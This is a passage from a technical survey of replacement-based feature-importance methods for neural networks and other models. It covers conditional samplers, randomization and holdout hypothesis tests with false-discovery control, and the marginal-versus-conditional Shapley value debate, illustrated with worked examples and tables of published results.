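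The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated scores, averaged over 50 repetitions, for five of the seven methods tested. DR-BART, the method Wang and colleagues recommend, uses an ensemble of decision trees to estimate the whole conditional distribution. Adversarial random forests model all the columns jointly. The subgroup method shuffles values among similar rows. The residual method predicts the column's mean from the other columns and adds a randomly chosen prediction error. Marginal shuffling ignores the other columns.

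| Dataset | DR-BART | Adversarial forest | Subgroups | Residuals | Marginal shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent columns | 0.023 | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.556 | 0.006 |
| Correlated columns | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 4.54 |
| Changing spread | 0.37 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 2.56 | 2.01 |
| Mean set by two signs | 0.51 | 1.29 | 78.1 | 1.60 | 80.0 |
| Extreme values | 0.087 | 0.206 | 0.051 | 0.881 | 0.279 |

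DR-BART was the most accurate on the middle three datasets and never did badly. Marginal shuffling works well when the columns are independent, but its errors are very large when x1 depends strongly on the others. The subgroup method failed on the fourth dataset because neither x2 nor x3 predicts x1 alone, so it couldn't find useful groups.

On the dataset with changing spread, a method can get the average score right and still be wrong about individual inputs. The exact score is x1² + x2², while shuffling gives x1² + 1, and both average 2 over the data. But for a row with x1 = 0.05 and x2 = 0.1, the exact score is 0.0125 and shuffling gives 1.0025. Wang and colleagues prove that using the same replacement distribution for every row gives a mean squared error of at least 2 on this dataset, however many substitutes the analyst draws.

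DR-BART also gives an interval for each score. The 90% intervals contained the exact score in 91% to 98% of the rows where x1 affected the output. The 95% intervals fell slightly short on the dataset with changing spread, where they contained the exact score 93% of the time.

The method's inventors chose these small problems and replaced the network with a known formula. These problems show how well each sampler recovers the score, but not whether a low score means the model ignores the position.

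### Turning a score into a hypothesis test

A replacement score is rarely exactly zero, so an analyst who wants a list of important positions needs a cut-off. Statisticians would normally test the null hypothesis that a position does not matter at all, and reject it when the data make it implausible. The standard null hypothesis is conditional independence, which says that the position carries no information about the output once the other positions are known.

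Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, point out that this null is useless for a dense neural network. The output is a deterministic function of all the inputs, so changing any one alters the output, if only in a late decimal place. The null is therefore false for every position that can vary, and a sufficiently precise test would report them all.

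Their null says instead that the observed output looks like a typical output after replacement. Suppose the analyst is looking for positions that raise the output. If t is the original output and t₁, …, t_K are the outputs after replacement, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of replacements with tₖ ≥ t) / (K + 1).

The added 1 counts the original output among the candidates. If the null hypothesis is true, the original output is equally likely to have any rank among them, so p is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Burns and colleagues call this the Interpretability Randomization Test. To detect changes in either direction, the analyst checks both ends of the distribution of outputs.

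In the three-bit example, the original output is 2. About 90% of the substitutes for x1 leave it at 2 and the rest lower it to 1. The p-value counts outputs at least as high as the original, so with K = 99 it averages 0.901. It is about 0.5 for x3 and exactly 1 for x2. None of these is close to significant, although the model adds x1 and x3.

This is because the test measures whether the observed output is surprising, and an output of 2 is expected from the context. A substitute that equals the original value always gives the original output, so it counts towards the p-value. The p-value therefore can't fall much below the probability of the original value given its context. If a language model gives "cup" a probability of 0.3 in a sentence, "cup" will almost never be significant at the 0.05 level, however the network uses the word.

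One substitute that changes the output is enough to establish functional dependence, so an analyst who wants only to establish that doesn't need a p-value. With 99 substitutes for x1, about ten change the output.

If the substitutes follow the data's conditional distribution exactly, the original value is another draw from that distribution, and the null is true for every position. The test then gives p-values of 0.05 or less for at most 5% of inputs, even at a position the model relies on heavily. For the test to detect importance in more inputs, the substitutes must differ systematically from the real values. Burns and colleagues allow for this by defining importance relative to an "uninformative" distribution that the analyst chooses, such as one that replaces an object with background.

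### Testing many positions

With 100 positions and a cut-off of 0.05, about five positions could be significant by chance even if the null were true for all of them. The usual remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported positions for which the null is true. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most (i/N)·α, where α is the chosen limit. It then reports the positions with the i smallest p-values.

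The correction for multiple testing determines how many substitutes the analyst needs. With N = 100 and α = 0.1, a single discovery requires a p-value of at most 0.001. The smallest p-value that K substitutes can give is 1/(K + 1), so K must be at least 999. Testing all 100 positions then takes about 100,000 forward passes for one input. At the 0.069 seconds per pass that Liu and colleagues measured, this would take nearly two hours without batching. If ten positions are strongly significant, the threshold for the tenth is 0.01, and K = 99 can be enough.

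The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. The Benjamini–Yekutieli variant works for any relationship between the tests, but it divides α by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N, which is about 5.2 for 100 positions. K must then be at least 5,187 to make a single discovery, which takes about 519,000 forward passes.

In *xplainfi*, a paper on feature-importance software, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) consider controlling the false discovery rate sufficient for most exploratory work. To confirm a finding, they suggest limiting the probability of even one false positive. The Bonferroni–Holm correction is a common way to do this.

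The analyst can avoid most of this computation when a position has few possible values. A residue in a protein can be any of 20 amino acids, so running the network on the 19 alternatives gives every output that a substitution there could produce. The analyst can store these outputs and look up the result for each substitute drawn, however many are needed. Testing 100 residues takes 1,900 forward passes, plus one for the original sequence.

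### The one-sample variant

Burns and colleagues also propose the One-Shot Feature Test, which needs only one substitute per position. For each position i, the analyst computes zᵢ, the original output minus the output after replacement. If the null is true, swapping the original and the substitute makes no difference to their distribution, so zᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones arose by chance. The analyst chooses the smallest cut-off z* for which

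(1 + number of zᵢ ≤ −z*) / (number of zᵢ ≥ z*) ≤ α

and reports the positions with zᵢ ≥ z*.

For example, if ten positions have differences of 0.5 or more and one has a difference of −0.5 or less, the ratio is (1 + 1)/10, which is just low enough for α = 0.2. Because of the added 1, the test reports either no positions or at least 1/α of them, which is ten at α = 0.1. It is therefore poorly suited to explaining one short input, and Burns and colleagues pool the positions of many inputs.

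A test for changes in either direction needs a second substitute for each position. The analyst uses the output from the second substitute as a reference point and compares the squared distances to it from the original output and the first substitute's output.

The false discovery guarantee holds if the differences are independent. For several independent inputs with at most N positions each, Burns and colleagues prove only that the false discovery rate is at most N·α. With 20 positions and α = 0.1, this bound is 2, which is uninformative because the rate can't exceed 1.

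### How the tests performed

Burns and colleagues simulated data in which each column had a 30% chance of coming from a distribution centred on 4 and otherwise came from a background distribution, which also supplied the substitutes. In one version, the background distribution was centred on 0. In the other, it was centred on a weighted sum of the earlier columns, which made the columns correlated. One model was a neural network trained to add the absolute values of 25 columns. The other took 100 columns, grouped into 50 pairs, and added a weight for each pair in which both absolute values were at least 3.

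The table shows the results of the one-sided tests, with a target false discovery rate of 0.2 and K = 100 for the randomization test. Each cell gives the actual false discovery rate, then the share of important columns that the test found.

| Columns | Model | Randomization test | One-shot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 / 0.979 | 0.212 / 0.962 |
| Independent | Threshold model | 0.002 / 0.393 | 0.006 / 0.836 |
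| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 / 0.716 | 0.142 / 0.611 |
| Correlated | Threshold model | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.073 / 0.025 |

The false discovery rate stayed below the target in every case but one, where it was barely above. Both tests found most of the important columns for the neural network, but almost none for the threshold model with correlated columns. The small K may explain part of the randomization test's weakness on the threshold model. With 100 columns, the smallest possible p-value, 1/101, is low enough to count as a discovery only if at least five columns have it.

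In these results, Burns and colleagues counted a column as important only if its value came from the distribution centred on 4, although the neural network uses all 25 columns for every input. Reporting a column with an ordinary value therefore counted as a false discovery, even though the output depended on it. Their tests found more of the important columns than LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods in most settings, but those methods weren't designed to find surprising values.

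Burns and colleagues then applied the one-shot test to 50 photographs, using an image-filling model to supply the substitutes. At a target rate of 0.2, the test selected 72 of 222 hand-chosen patches. In a photograph of two impala, it selected only the one on the right, whereas LIME had selected only the one on the left. Replacing the right-hand animal sharply lowered the probability of "impala", while replacing the other hardly changed it.

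Some selections were mistakes caused by bad substitutes. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.05. But replacing a patch of empty sky also lowered it, to 0.81, because the filling looked unnatural, so the test selected the sky too. Results also depended on the exact outlines of the patches. When the researchers shifted automatically chosen patches by one pixel in each direction, two sets of selections shared on average 75% of their combined patches.

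An experiment on text tested 95,518 words in 1,000 film reviews and used the language model BERT both to classify the reviews and to suggest substitutes. At a target rate of 0.15, the test selected about 4% of the words, including "terrible", "disappointed" and "pleased". These look sensible, but if the substitutes had followed the same distribution as the reviewers' words, the original words would have had no systematic advantage and the test would have found almost nothing. The result therefore depends on some difference between BERT's word choices and the reviewers', perhaps that BERT's were blander.

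### Testing the label instead of the output

*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) presents a test that looks very similar but addresses a different problem. It is designed for scientists who want to know which measurements carry information about an outcome, such as which genes predict the response to a drug. The null hypothesis is that the column and the true label are conditionally independent. This can be true because the label comes from the world, not from the network.

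The scientist trains a model on one part of the data and measures its average error on the rest. The next step, done K times, is to replace the column's value in every held-out row with a conditional draw and measure the error again. To get the p-value, the scientist counts the replacements with an error no higher than the original, adds 1, and divides the total by K + 1. A low p-value means the real values led to better predictions than plausible substitutes did.

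This test can give a different result from a replacement score. If the three-bit model, x1 + x3, is predicting a label that equals x3 + ½, its error is x1 − ½, so its squared error is ¼ whether x1 is 0 or 1. Replacing x1 changes the predictions but not the squared error, so the p-value is 1. That is correct about the label, which is unrelated to x1, but it doesn't show that the model ignores x1. The test can also miss a column that does predict the label if the model failed to learn to use it. This fits Tansey and colleagues' finding that more accurate models usually led to more discoveries.

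Burk and colleagues distinguish between explaining one fitted model, what a training method tends to produce, and how the data arose. A replacement score helps explain one fitted model, while the holdout test uses a fitted model to help explain how the data arose.

In their main simulation, Tansey and colleagues generated 100 datasets with 500 correlated columns, 40 of which affected the label. The target false discovery rate was 10%. When they shuffled columns without regard to the others, the actual rate was nearly 80%. When they drew replacement values from an estimated conditional distribution instead, the rate was much closer to the target but still above it.

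To correct the remaining error, they estimated each conditional distribution 100 times from resampled data to get rough upper and lower limits on each substitute's probability. They then gave more weight to the substitutes that counted against a discovery and less to the others. This brought the false discovery rate close to 10% with little loss of true discoveries. They also made the test 10 to 100 times faster for large K by storing the model's error for a grid of possible values in each row and sampling from the stored errors.

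A p-value assumes that the scientist decided in advance how much data to collect. Adding data whenever the result is almost significant raises the risk of a false positive. Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, study a version that allows the scientist to stop at any time. For each new row, the scientist computes

e = 1 + λ·(error with a substitute − error with the real value),

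where the errors lie between 0 and 1, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. If the null is true, e averages 1, so multiplying the values for successive rows gives no systematic growth. The product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and the scientist can reject the null as soon as it does. For instance, if λ is 0.5 and the errors are always 0.6 with a substitute and 0.2 with the real value, each row multiplies the total by 1.2, and it passes 20 after 17 rows.

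This guarantee is exact only if the substitutes come from the true conditional distribution. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues show that the excess risk of a false positive shrinks quickly as the estimate of that distribution improves, and that earlier bounds on this excess risk were too high because they were derived for the worst possible test statistic.

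## Choosing the replacement distribution

A position's replacement score can vary greatly depending on where the substitutes come from, even for the same network and input. Covert and colleagues list methods that insert zeros, default values, blurred pixels, uniform random values, values from other rows, or values that fit the context. Each choice measures something different about the network.

### Five ways to replace a value

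The table shows what each method measures and the scores it gives in the three-bit example at (1, 1, 1). The score of x2 is always zero because the model does not use x2.

| Replacement | What the score measures | x1 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | the change if the value were 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean, here ½ | the change if the value were average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | the average change if all possible values were equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
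| Marginal | the average change if the value came from a random row | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | the average change if the value came from a random row that matches the kept values | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Zero has the same weakness as any fixed baseline: a position that already holds the baseline value always scores 0, even if the prediction depends on it. A mean may be a value the input can never take, such as 0.5 for a bit or the average of two word embeddings. A mask token works well only if training often replaced inputs with it, in which case the masked output approximates the network's average output over plausible values. Otherwise, the mask is another off-distribution input.

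Uniform and marginal replacement agree here only because x1 is a fair coin. Suppose instead that a binary column records a disease that 1% of patients have, and flipping its value changes the output by 1. For a healthy patient, uniform replacement gives a score of 0.5 and marginal replacement gives 0.01.

For x1, marginal replacement gives 0.5 and conditional replacement gives 0.1, and both are correct. Marginal replacement draws x1 as 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of x2, so the output changes half the time. Conditional replacement draws x1 given that x2 is 1, which makes x1 = 0 unlikely. The first score measures how strongly the model responds to x1, and the second measures how much the output would vary if every input except x1 were known.

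If the analyst only wants to detect functional dependence, marginal draws are more efficient in this example. Ten marginal draws all match the original value about 0.1% of the time, compared with 35% for ten conditional draws.

### Combinations the network never saw

Marginal replacement creates unrealistic inputs. At (1, 1, 1), half of the marginal draws make x1 and x2 disagree, although these inputs disagree in only a tenth of real rows. This is harmless when the model is a simple known formula, but training constrains a network's output very little on rare combinations and not at all on impossible ones.

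Suppose x2 always equals x1, and the network computes x1 + x3 + 10·x1·(1 − x2). The last term is zero on every real row, so removing it would not lower the training loss. On a row where all three inputs are 1, marginal replacement sets x2 to 0 half the time, which raises the output from 2 to 12 and gives x2 a score of 50. Conditional replacement keeps x2 at 1, so its score is 0.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* that this extrapolation makes marginal replacement misleading for flexible models with correlated columns. They studied permutation importance, which shuffles one column across the rows and measures how much the prediction error rises. For example, if a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

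In their main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten columns plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for x1 to x5, 0 for x6, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x7 to x10. Each column was uniform between 0 and 1, and all were independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. They trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression, each on 2,000 rows, and repeated this on many simulated datasets.

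When the columns were independent, all three models ranked them correctly. When x1 and x2 were correlated, the forest and the network ranked them above x3, x4 and x5, which had the same weight as x1 and x2, and often above x9, which had a larger weight. The linear regression still ranked every column correctly.

More data only partly solved the problem. In a second version, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of x1 and x2 to 0.8, which should have given them an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. At high correlation, their average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 rows.

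A smaller simulation shows why this happens. The outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 was irrelevant but strongly correlated with x1. The forest's predictions followed x1 where it had data. In the corners without data, where one variable is high and the other low, some trees used data with a similar x1 and others used data with a similar x2. The forest's average in those corners therefore depended on both variables, and shuffling x2 moved many rows there. Neural networks failed differently, because their outputs varied much more from one network to another away from the data.

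The forest's output in the corners changes with x2, so shuffling correctly detects functional dependence. But the forest's high score for x2 does not show that x2 helps predict the outcome, or that the forest's output depends on x2 as much for realistic inputs.

### Remedies tested in 2026

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the main simulation with conditional draws as well as shuffling. Hooker and Mentch had proved that, in a linear regression, shuffling gives a column with weight β an average score of 2β² times the column's variance, while conditional replacement gives 2β² times the variance that remains once the other columns are known.

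A column distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so shuffling should give x1 a score of 0.167. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate a score of 0.033 for conditional replacement when the correlation parameter is 0.9. In their table, the correct scores of the other columns are also about 5% higher in this case, which must be a mistake, because those columns are still independent of all the others.

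Over 50 simulated datasets, the scores of x1 and x2 under shuffling were close to 0.167 in the linear regression and the neural network, and higher in the random forest. With conditional draws, the scores were close to 0.033 in the first two models and varied more in the forest.

Marginal replacement should give a score of 0.167 for a model that has learned the correct weight. Borgonovo and colleagues count this score as wrong because they treat the conditional score as the ground truth and every higher score as an error. In their network, the gap between 0.167 and 0.033 arises because the two scores measure different things, as does the gap between 0.5 and 0.1 in the three-bit example. Only the forest's additional increase is a sign of extrapolation.

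Extrapolation distorted the scores much more in a second experiment, which used 506 rows of Boston housing data. The model was a linear regression with interactions between pairs of columns, and it explained 92% of the variance in the test prices. Shuffling ZN, a zoning variable, gave a score of about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. Conditional draws reduced the score to 0.72 and made the tax rate and access to highways the most important columns.

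SHAP had the same problem with this model. For one house, it attributed 448 to the tax rate, although the predicted price was 6. The model predicted prices around −1,000 for some of the altered inputs used to compute that attribution. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, probably because a forest averages observed prices and can't predict outside their range.

Burk and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the outcome is 2·x1 + x3 plus noise, and an irrelevant input, x2, has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. In a random forest, shuffling gave x2 a score of 0.152, while conditional replacement gave it 0.004. The score for x1 also fell, from 6.7 to 3.1, although the forest clearly uses x1.

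Hooker and Mentch also suggest removing or shuffling a column and then training a new model. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining. Retraining avoids extrapolation, but the new model can learn to use other columns instead, so the result doesn't show whether the original model used temperature.

### The case for breaking the correlations

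In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement by distinguishing a property of the world from the number an analyst enters for it in the model. A house's tax rate may be correlated with its location, but an analyst can enter any number in the tax column without changing the location column. The inputs cause the output in the simple sense that the computer calculates it from them.

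To measure a cause's effect, an experimenter sets the cause independently of everything else, as in a clinical trial that assigns treatments at random. Janzing and colleagues show that setting some of a model's inputs independently leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. The analyst should therefore average over the marginal distribution of those other inputs, even if they are correlated with the ones that were set.

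Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, agrees and regards extrapolation as a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly. That is fair, but a practical problem can still make a score useless, as the attribution of 448 shows.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* takes a middle position and supports it with two experiments on Shapley values, which divide the difference between the output and its average among the inputs. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked columns to their average values. The predicted risk fell much more when they ranked the columns by marginal Shapley values than when they used conditional ones.

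This result is close to circular. In a logistic regression, the marginal Shapley value of a column is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when the column is set to its average. The experiments by Janzing and colleagues have the same weakness, because they use this quantity as the true attribution.

The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a sparse regression, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit across the group and identified more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. Chen and colleagues conclude that marginal values are better for explaining a model and conditional values for learning about the data. Fitting a less sparse regression and using marginal values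 also spread the credit, and took seconds instead of six hours.

### Replacing a position and keeping it

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to the replacement score, because Shapley values use the conditional distribution differently. The replacement test keeps the other positions fixed and draws a substitute for position i given their values. If the network ignores position i, no substitute changes the output, so the score is exactly zero.

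Conditional Shapley values also require the analyst to keep position i and redraw the other positions given its value. In the three-bit example, the average output is 1.0 when nothing is known. Learning that x2 = 1 raises the chance that x1 = 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the expected output to 1.4, so x2 receives credit for this increase even though the model ignores it.

To compute the full Shapley values, the analyst reveals the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect over all six possible orders. In the three orders where x2 comes before x1, x2 adds 0.4 and x1 adds 0.1. In the other three, x1 adds 0.5 and x2 adds nothing.

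| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional replacement score | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Marginal replacement score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both sets of Shapley values add up to 1, the difference between the output (2) and its average (1). Replacement scores don't have to add up to any particular total.

Rozenfeld derives a general formula for a linear model with two columns of equal variance. If the model ignores one column and gives the other a weight of β, the ignored column receives an attribution of ½·ρ·β·x, where ρ is the correlation between the columns and x is the ignored column's distance from its average. In the three-bit example, ρ is 0.8, β is 1 and x is ½, so the attribution is 0.2.

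Janzing and colleagues object to conditional Shapley values mainly because they can give credit to inputs the network ignores. Conditional replacement of a single position doesn't have this problem, but it can miss an input the network uses, such as one of two identical columns.

### The defence of conditional values

Kjersti Aas's group and Christopher Frye's group both defend conditional Shapley values. According to Chen and colleagues, Frye's group replies that marginal values require running the model on impossible inputs. Aas's group treats the conditional average as the correct target and has developed ways to estimate it for correlated columns. One of these methods gives real rows more weight the more closely they match the kept values.

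Covert and colleagues add an argument from probability theory. Suppose a model gives the exact probability of an event as ½·(x1 + x3), and someone knows that x2 and x3 are 1 but doesn't know x1. The correct probability is 0.95, because x1 is 1 in nine of ten such cases. Conditional averaging gives this answer, while marginal averaging gives 0.75. This supports conditional averaging for working out what a prediction should be when an input is missing, which is a different question from which inputs the model's calculation uses.

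Another reply is that credit for an ignored input can be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes this view in connection with redlining, where a lender uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for race. A model that never receives race can still make decisions that depend on it indirectly. In a similar case, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index credit because it was correlated with waist size and the model's other inputs.

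Frye and colleagues also propose using causal knowledge to divide the credit among inputs, by including only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x1 causes x2, x1 gets a value of 0.5 and x2 gets 0. If x2 causes x1, x1 gets 0.1 and x2 gets 0.4. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation.

Rozenfeld points out that the ordinary conditional values are the average of these two results, and concludes that the method confuses correlation with causation. This objection is a good reason not to interpret the values causally, but it doesn't undermine them as a measure of the information each input provides.

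Even as a measure of information, conditional Shapley values depend on which columns the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues prove this for duplicate columns. Suppose a model multiplies two independent fair coins, A and B, and both are 1. Each coin receives a value of 0.375. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, then A receives 0.417 and B and C receive 0.167 each. The output hasn't changed for any real input, but A now looks more important than B and C together.

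A non-zero conditional Shapley value is therefore not evidence that the network uses an input. To investigate whether it does, an analyst can use conditional replacement to study behaviour on realistic inputs, and marginal replacement to look for dependence that realistic inputs don't reveal. A large gap between the conditional and marginal scores may come from correlation or from extrapolation. Examining the network's outputs on the unrealistic inputs that marginal replacement creates helps to distinguish the two.

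### How to build a conditional sampler

For a table, the simplest sampler is the residual method, which adds a randomly chosen error to a regression's prediction. This can produce impossible values. For example, if a column runs from 0 to 1, a prediction of 0.95 plus an error of 0.1 gives a substitute of 1.05.

Borgonovo and colleagues keep each substitute within its column's observed range. They first convert each value to a normal score according to its rank, so that the median becomes 0 and extreme values lie about two or three units away. They then predict the column's score from the other columns' scores, add a randomly chosen error, and convert the result back to the value with the corresponding rank.

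They prove that these substitutes have the correct distribution if the normal scores of all the columns are jointly normal. When this assumption fails, the method can do badly. In one run of Wang and colleagues' simulations, its mean squared error was 2.49 on the dataset with changing spread and 4.3 on the dataset whose mean depended on two signs, compared with 0.45 and 0.40 for DR-BART.

Knockoffs are synthetic columns that an analyst can swap with the originals without changing the joint distribution. They are designed for statistical tests and don't always make good replacement values. An exact copy of every column satisfies the definition, but replacing a value with its copy leaves the prediction unchanged, so the score is always zero. Borgonovo and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim that knockoffs and conditional draws must give the same score. In their housing data, the column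 ZN scored 54 with knockoffs and 0.72 with the regression method.

Tree methods group similar rows and draw substitutes from the group that matches the kept values. An adversarial random forest finds its groups by learning to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones, then improving the synthetic rows until it can no longer tell them apart. It can handle categories as well as numbers. The version Burk and colleagues tested replaced three penguins' body masses of 3,750, 4,200 and 4,650 grams with 4,298, 3,850 and 3,989 grams.

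Density regression, the approach behind DR-BART, models only the column being replaced, so irrelevant columns affect it less. When Wang and colleagues added up to 20 columns of noise to their simulations, the adversarial forest's error rose sharply, while density regression's error remained far more stable.

For images, inpainting models learn to fill a hidden region from the pixels around it. The analyst needs a model that can produce many different fillings for the same region, rather than only a single best guess. For text, a masked language model uses the words on both sides of a gap to give a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A left-to-right model may produce words that don't fit what comes next.

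### How sampler errors affect the score

Suppose a sampler for the three-bit example sets x1 to 0 with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. The score of x1 at (1, 1, 1) is then 0.2 instead of 0.1. In general, the error in a score is at most the largest squared change in the output that any substitute can cause, multiplied by the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of values. In the example, the largest squared change is 1 and the distance is 0.1.

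Wang and colleagues use this kind of bound to prove that the score converges to its true value at least as fast as the sampler does. The proof requires C to be finite for every substitute the sampler might draw, including unrealistic ones. If 1% of the draws are impossible combinations that change the output by 100, they add 100 to the score. A nearly correct sampler can therefore still give a very misleading score for a network that extrapolates badly.

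A sampler that varies too much usually makes the score too high, and one that varies too little makes it too low. A sampler can vary too little when it has memorised the rows it is supposed to replace. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues divide the data into five parts, train the sampler on four and compute scores on the fifth.

### Checking a sampler

If samplers give explicit probabilities, the analyst can compare them by held-out likelihood. In rows not used to fit the sampler, the analyst hides each real value, looks up the probability the sampler gives it, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities. In the three-bit example, the correct sampler for x1 averages −0.325, the sampler with the 0.2 error averages −0.362, and marginal replacement averages −0.693. These averages rank the samplers correctly, but with real data the best possible average is unknown, so even the sampler with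 the highest average may be poor.

The analyst can also train a classifier to distinguish real rows from rows with one replaced value. In the three-bit example, a classifier can label a row real whenever x1 equals x2. With marginal replacement, it correctly labels 90% of the real rows and 50% of the replaced ones, or 70% overall. With the correct sampler, no classifier can do better than 50%.

With equal numbers of real and replaced rows, twice the classifier's expected accuracy on new rows, minus 1, is a lower bound on the average total variation distance. An accuracy of 70% means the distance is at least 0.4. An accuracy near 50% is less informative because the classifier may be too weak to find the difference.

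The classifier also can't detect a sampler that copies the original values, because every replaced row is identical to a real one. To detect copying, the analyst can predict the substitutes from the kept positions, then check whether adding the original value improves the predictions. It shouldn't if the sampler is correct, because the substitute and the original are independent given the kept positions.

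The last check is to look at the substitutes and the outputs they produce. A scatter plot of two columns shows whether the altered rows fall outside the real data, and unnatural fillings in images are often easy to recognise. Borgonovo and colleagues plot the distribution of the model's predictions for the original and altered rows. In their housing data, shuffling the ZN column produced a long tail of extreme predictions, which disappeared when they used conditional draws instead.

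A correct sampler must leave the overall distribution of outputs unchanged, so this plot can expose an incorrect one. It also shows the kind of extrapolation that distorts scores most. But a bad sampler can also leave that distribution unchanged. In the three-bit example, marginal replacement of x1 breaks its link with x2, yet the outputs 0, 1 and 2 still occur in a quarter, a half and a quarter of the rows.

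## Inputs that single-position replacement misses

Replacing one position at a time can give a score of zero to a position the network uses, even with a perfect sampler and unlimited draws. Wang and colleagues list three possible causes of a zero. The network may ignore the position. The other positions may determine its value, so that every substitute equals the original. Or the substitutes may differ from the original but all give the same output.

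The easiest check is to look at the substitutes. If they all equal the original, the analyst has run the network on the same input every time and learned nothing about whether the prediction depends on that position.

### Predictable inputs

If x2 in the three-bit example matches x1 with probability c instead of 0.9, a substitute for x1 at (1, 1, 1) is 0 with probability 1 − c. A substitute of 0 changes the output of x1 + x3 by 1, so the score of x1 is 1 − c.

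| c | Conditional score of x1 | Marginal score of x1 | Derivative for x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The model is the same in every row. When c is 0.99, there is a 37% chance that all 100 conditional draws match the original.

The same thing happens gradually with continuous columns as their correlation grows. For a model that outputs x1, where x1 has variance 1 and correlation ρ with x2, Wang and colleagues calculate an average conditional score of 2(1 − ρ²), which is only 0.04 at ρ = 0.99.

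Zintgraf and colleagues noticed this effect in photographs. With conditional replacement, a pixel scores highly only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its neighbours. They consider this an advantage. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal replacement highlighted many easily predicted pixels, while the conditional map concentrated more on the object.

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016) compared the top 5% of pixels ranked by gradient size with the top 5% ranked by single-pixel replacement. The pixels with the largest gradients lay mainly on the object, whereas those picked by replacement lay mostly along its outline. This may be partly because a pixel in the middle of a smooth surface is easier to guess than one on an edge. If so, the outline partly reflects how predictable the photograph's pixels are, and not only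 what the classifier uses.

### Whether a low score is an underestimate

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, treat these low scores as errors. Their example is a linear model with three columns of variance 1, in which x1 and x2 have correlation ρ and x3 is independent of both. Conditional replacement gives x1 an importance of β₁²(1 − ρ²), which is half the average replacement score, where β₁ is the weight of x1. If the weights are 1, 1 and 0.3 and ρ is 0.99, x1 and x2 each get 0.02 while x3 gets 0.09, so the column with the smallest weight ranks first.

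Hooker and Mentch prefer conditional replacement because it avoids extrapolation. Zhu and Apley reply that underestimating a column is just as serious, and propose a method that they say avoids both problems. It builds on accumulated local effects, which an analyst computes as follows:

1. Divide the column's range into short intervals.
2. For each row, move the column's value from the lower edge of its interval to the upper edge, leave the other columns alone, and record the change in the output.
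3. Average the changes within each interval and add up the averages from left to right, which gives a curve.
4. Take the variance of the curve over the data as the column's importance.

For the linear model, each curve's slope is the column's weight, so the importances are 1, 1 and 0.09 regardless of the correlation. The method needs no conditional sampler and takes far less computation than most alternatives.

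It can still extrapolate, though. If x2 is an exact copy of x1, even a short step in x1 alone produces an input unlike any in the data. A network that computes x1 + x3 + 10·(x1 − x2) gives the same output as x1 + x3 on every real row, but its curve for x1 has a slope of 11 instead of 1. The steps also require values with a natural order, which words don't have. The result is one number per column for the whole dataset, so it doesn't explain individual predictions.

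As with the conditional and marginal scores in the previous section, whether 0.02 is too low depends on what the analyst wants to measure.

### Redundancy inside the model

Replacing one position at a time can also fail when the positions are independent. For example, h = min(1, x1 + x3) computes x1 OR x3 when the inputs are bits, and at (1, 1, 1) it gives the "1 OR 1" example from the first section. The sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so the gradient is zero, and changing either bit alone leaves the output at 1. Every single-position score is therefore zero, whether the replacements are drawn from the conditional or the marginal distribution.

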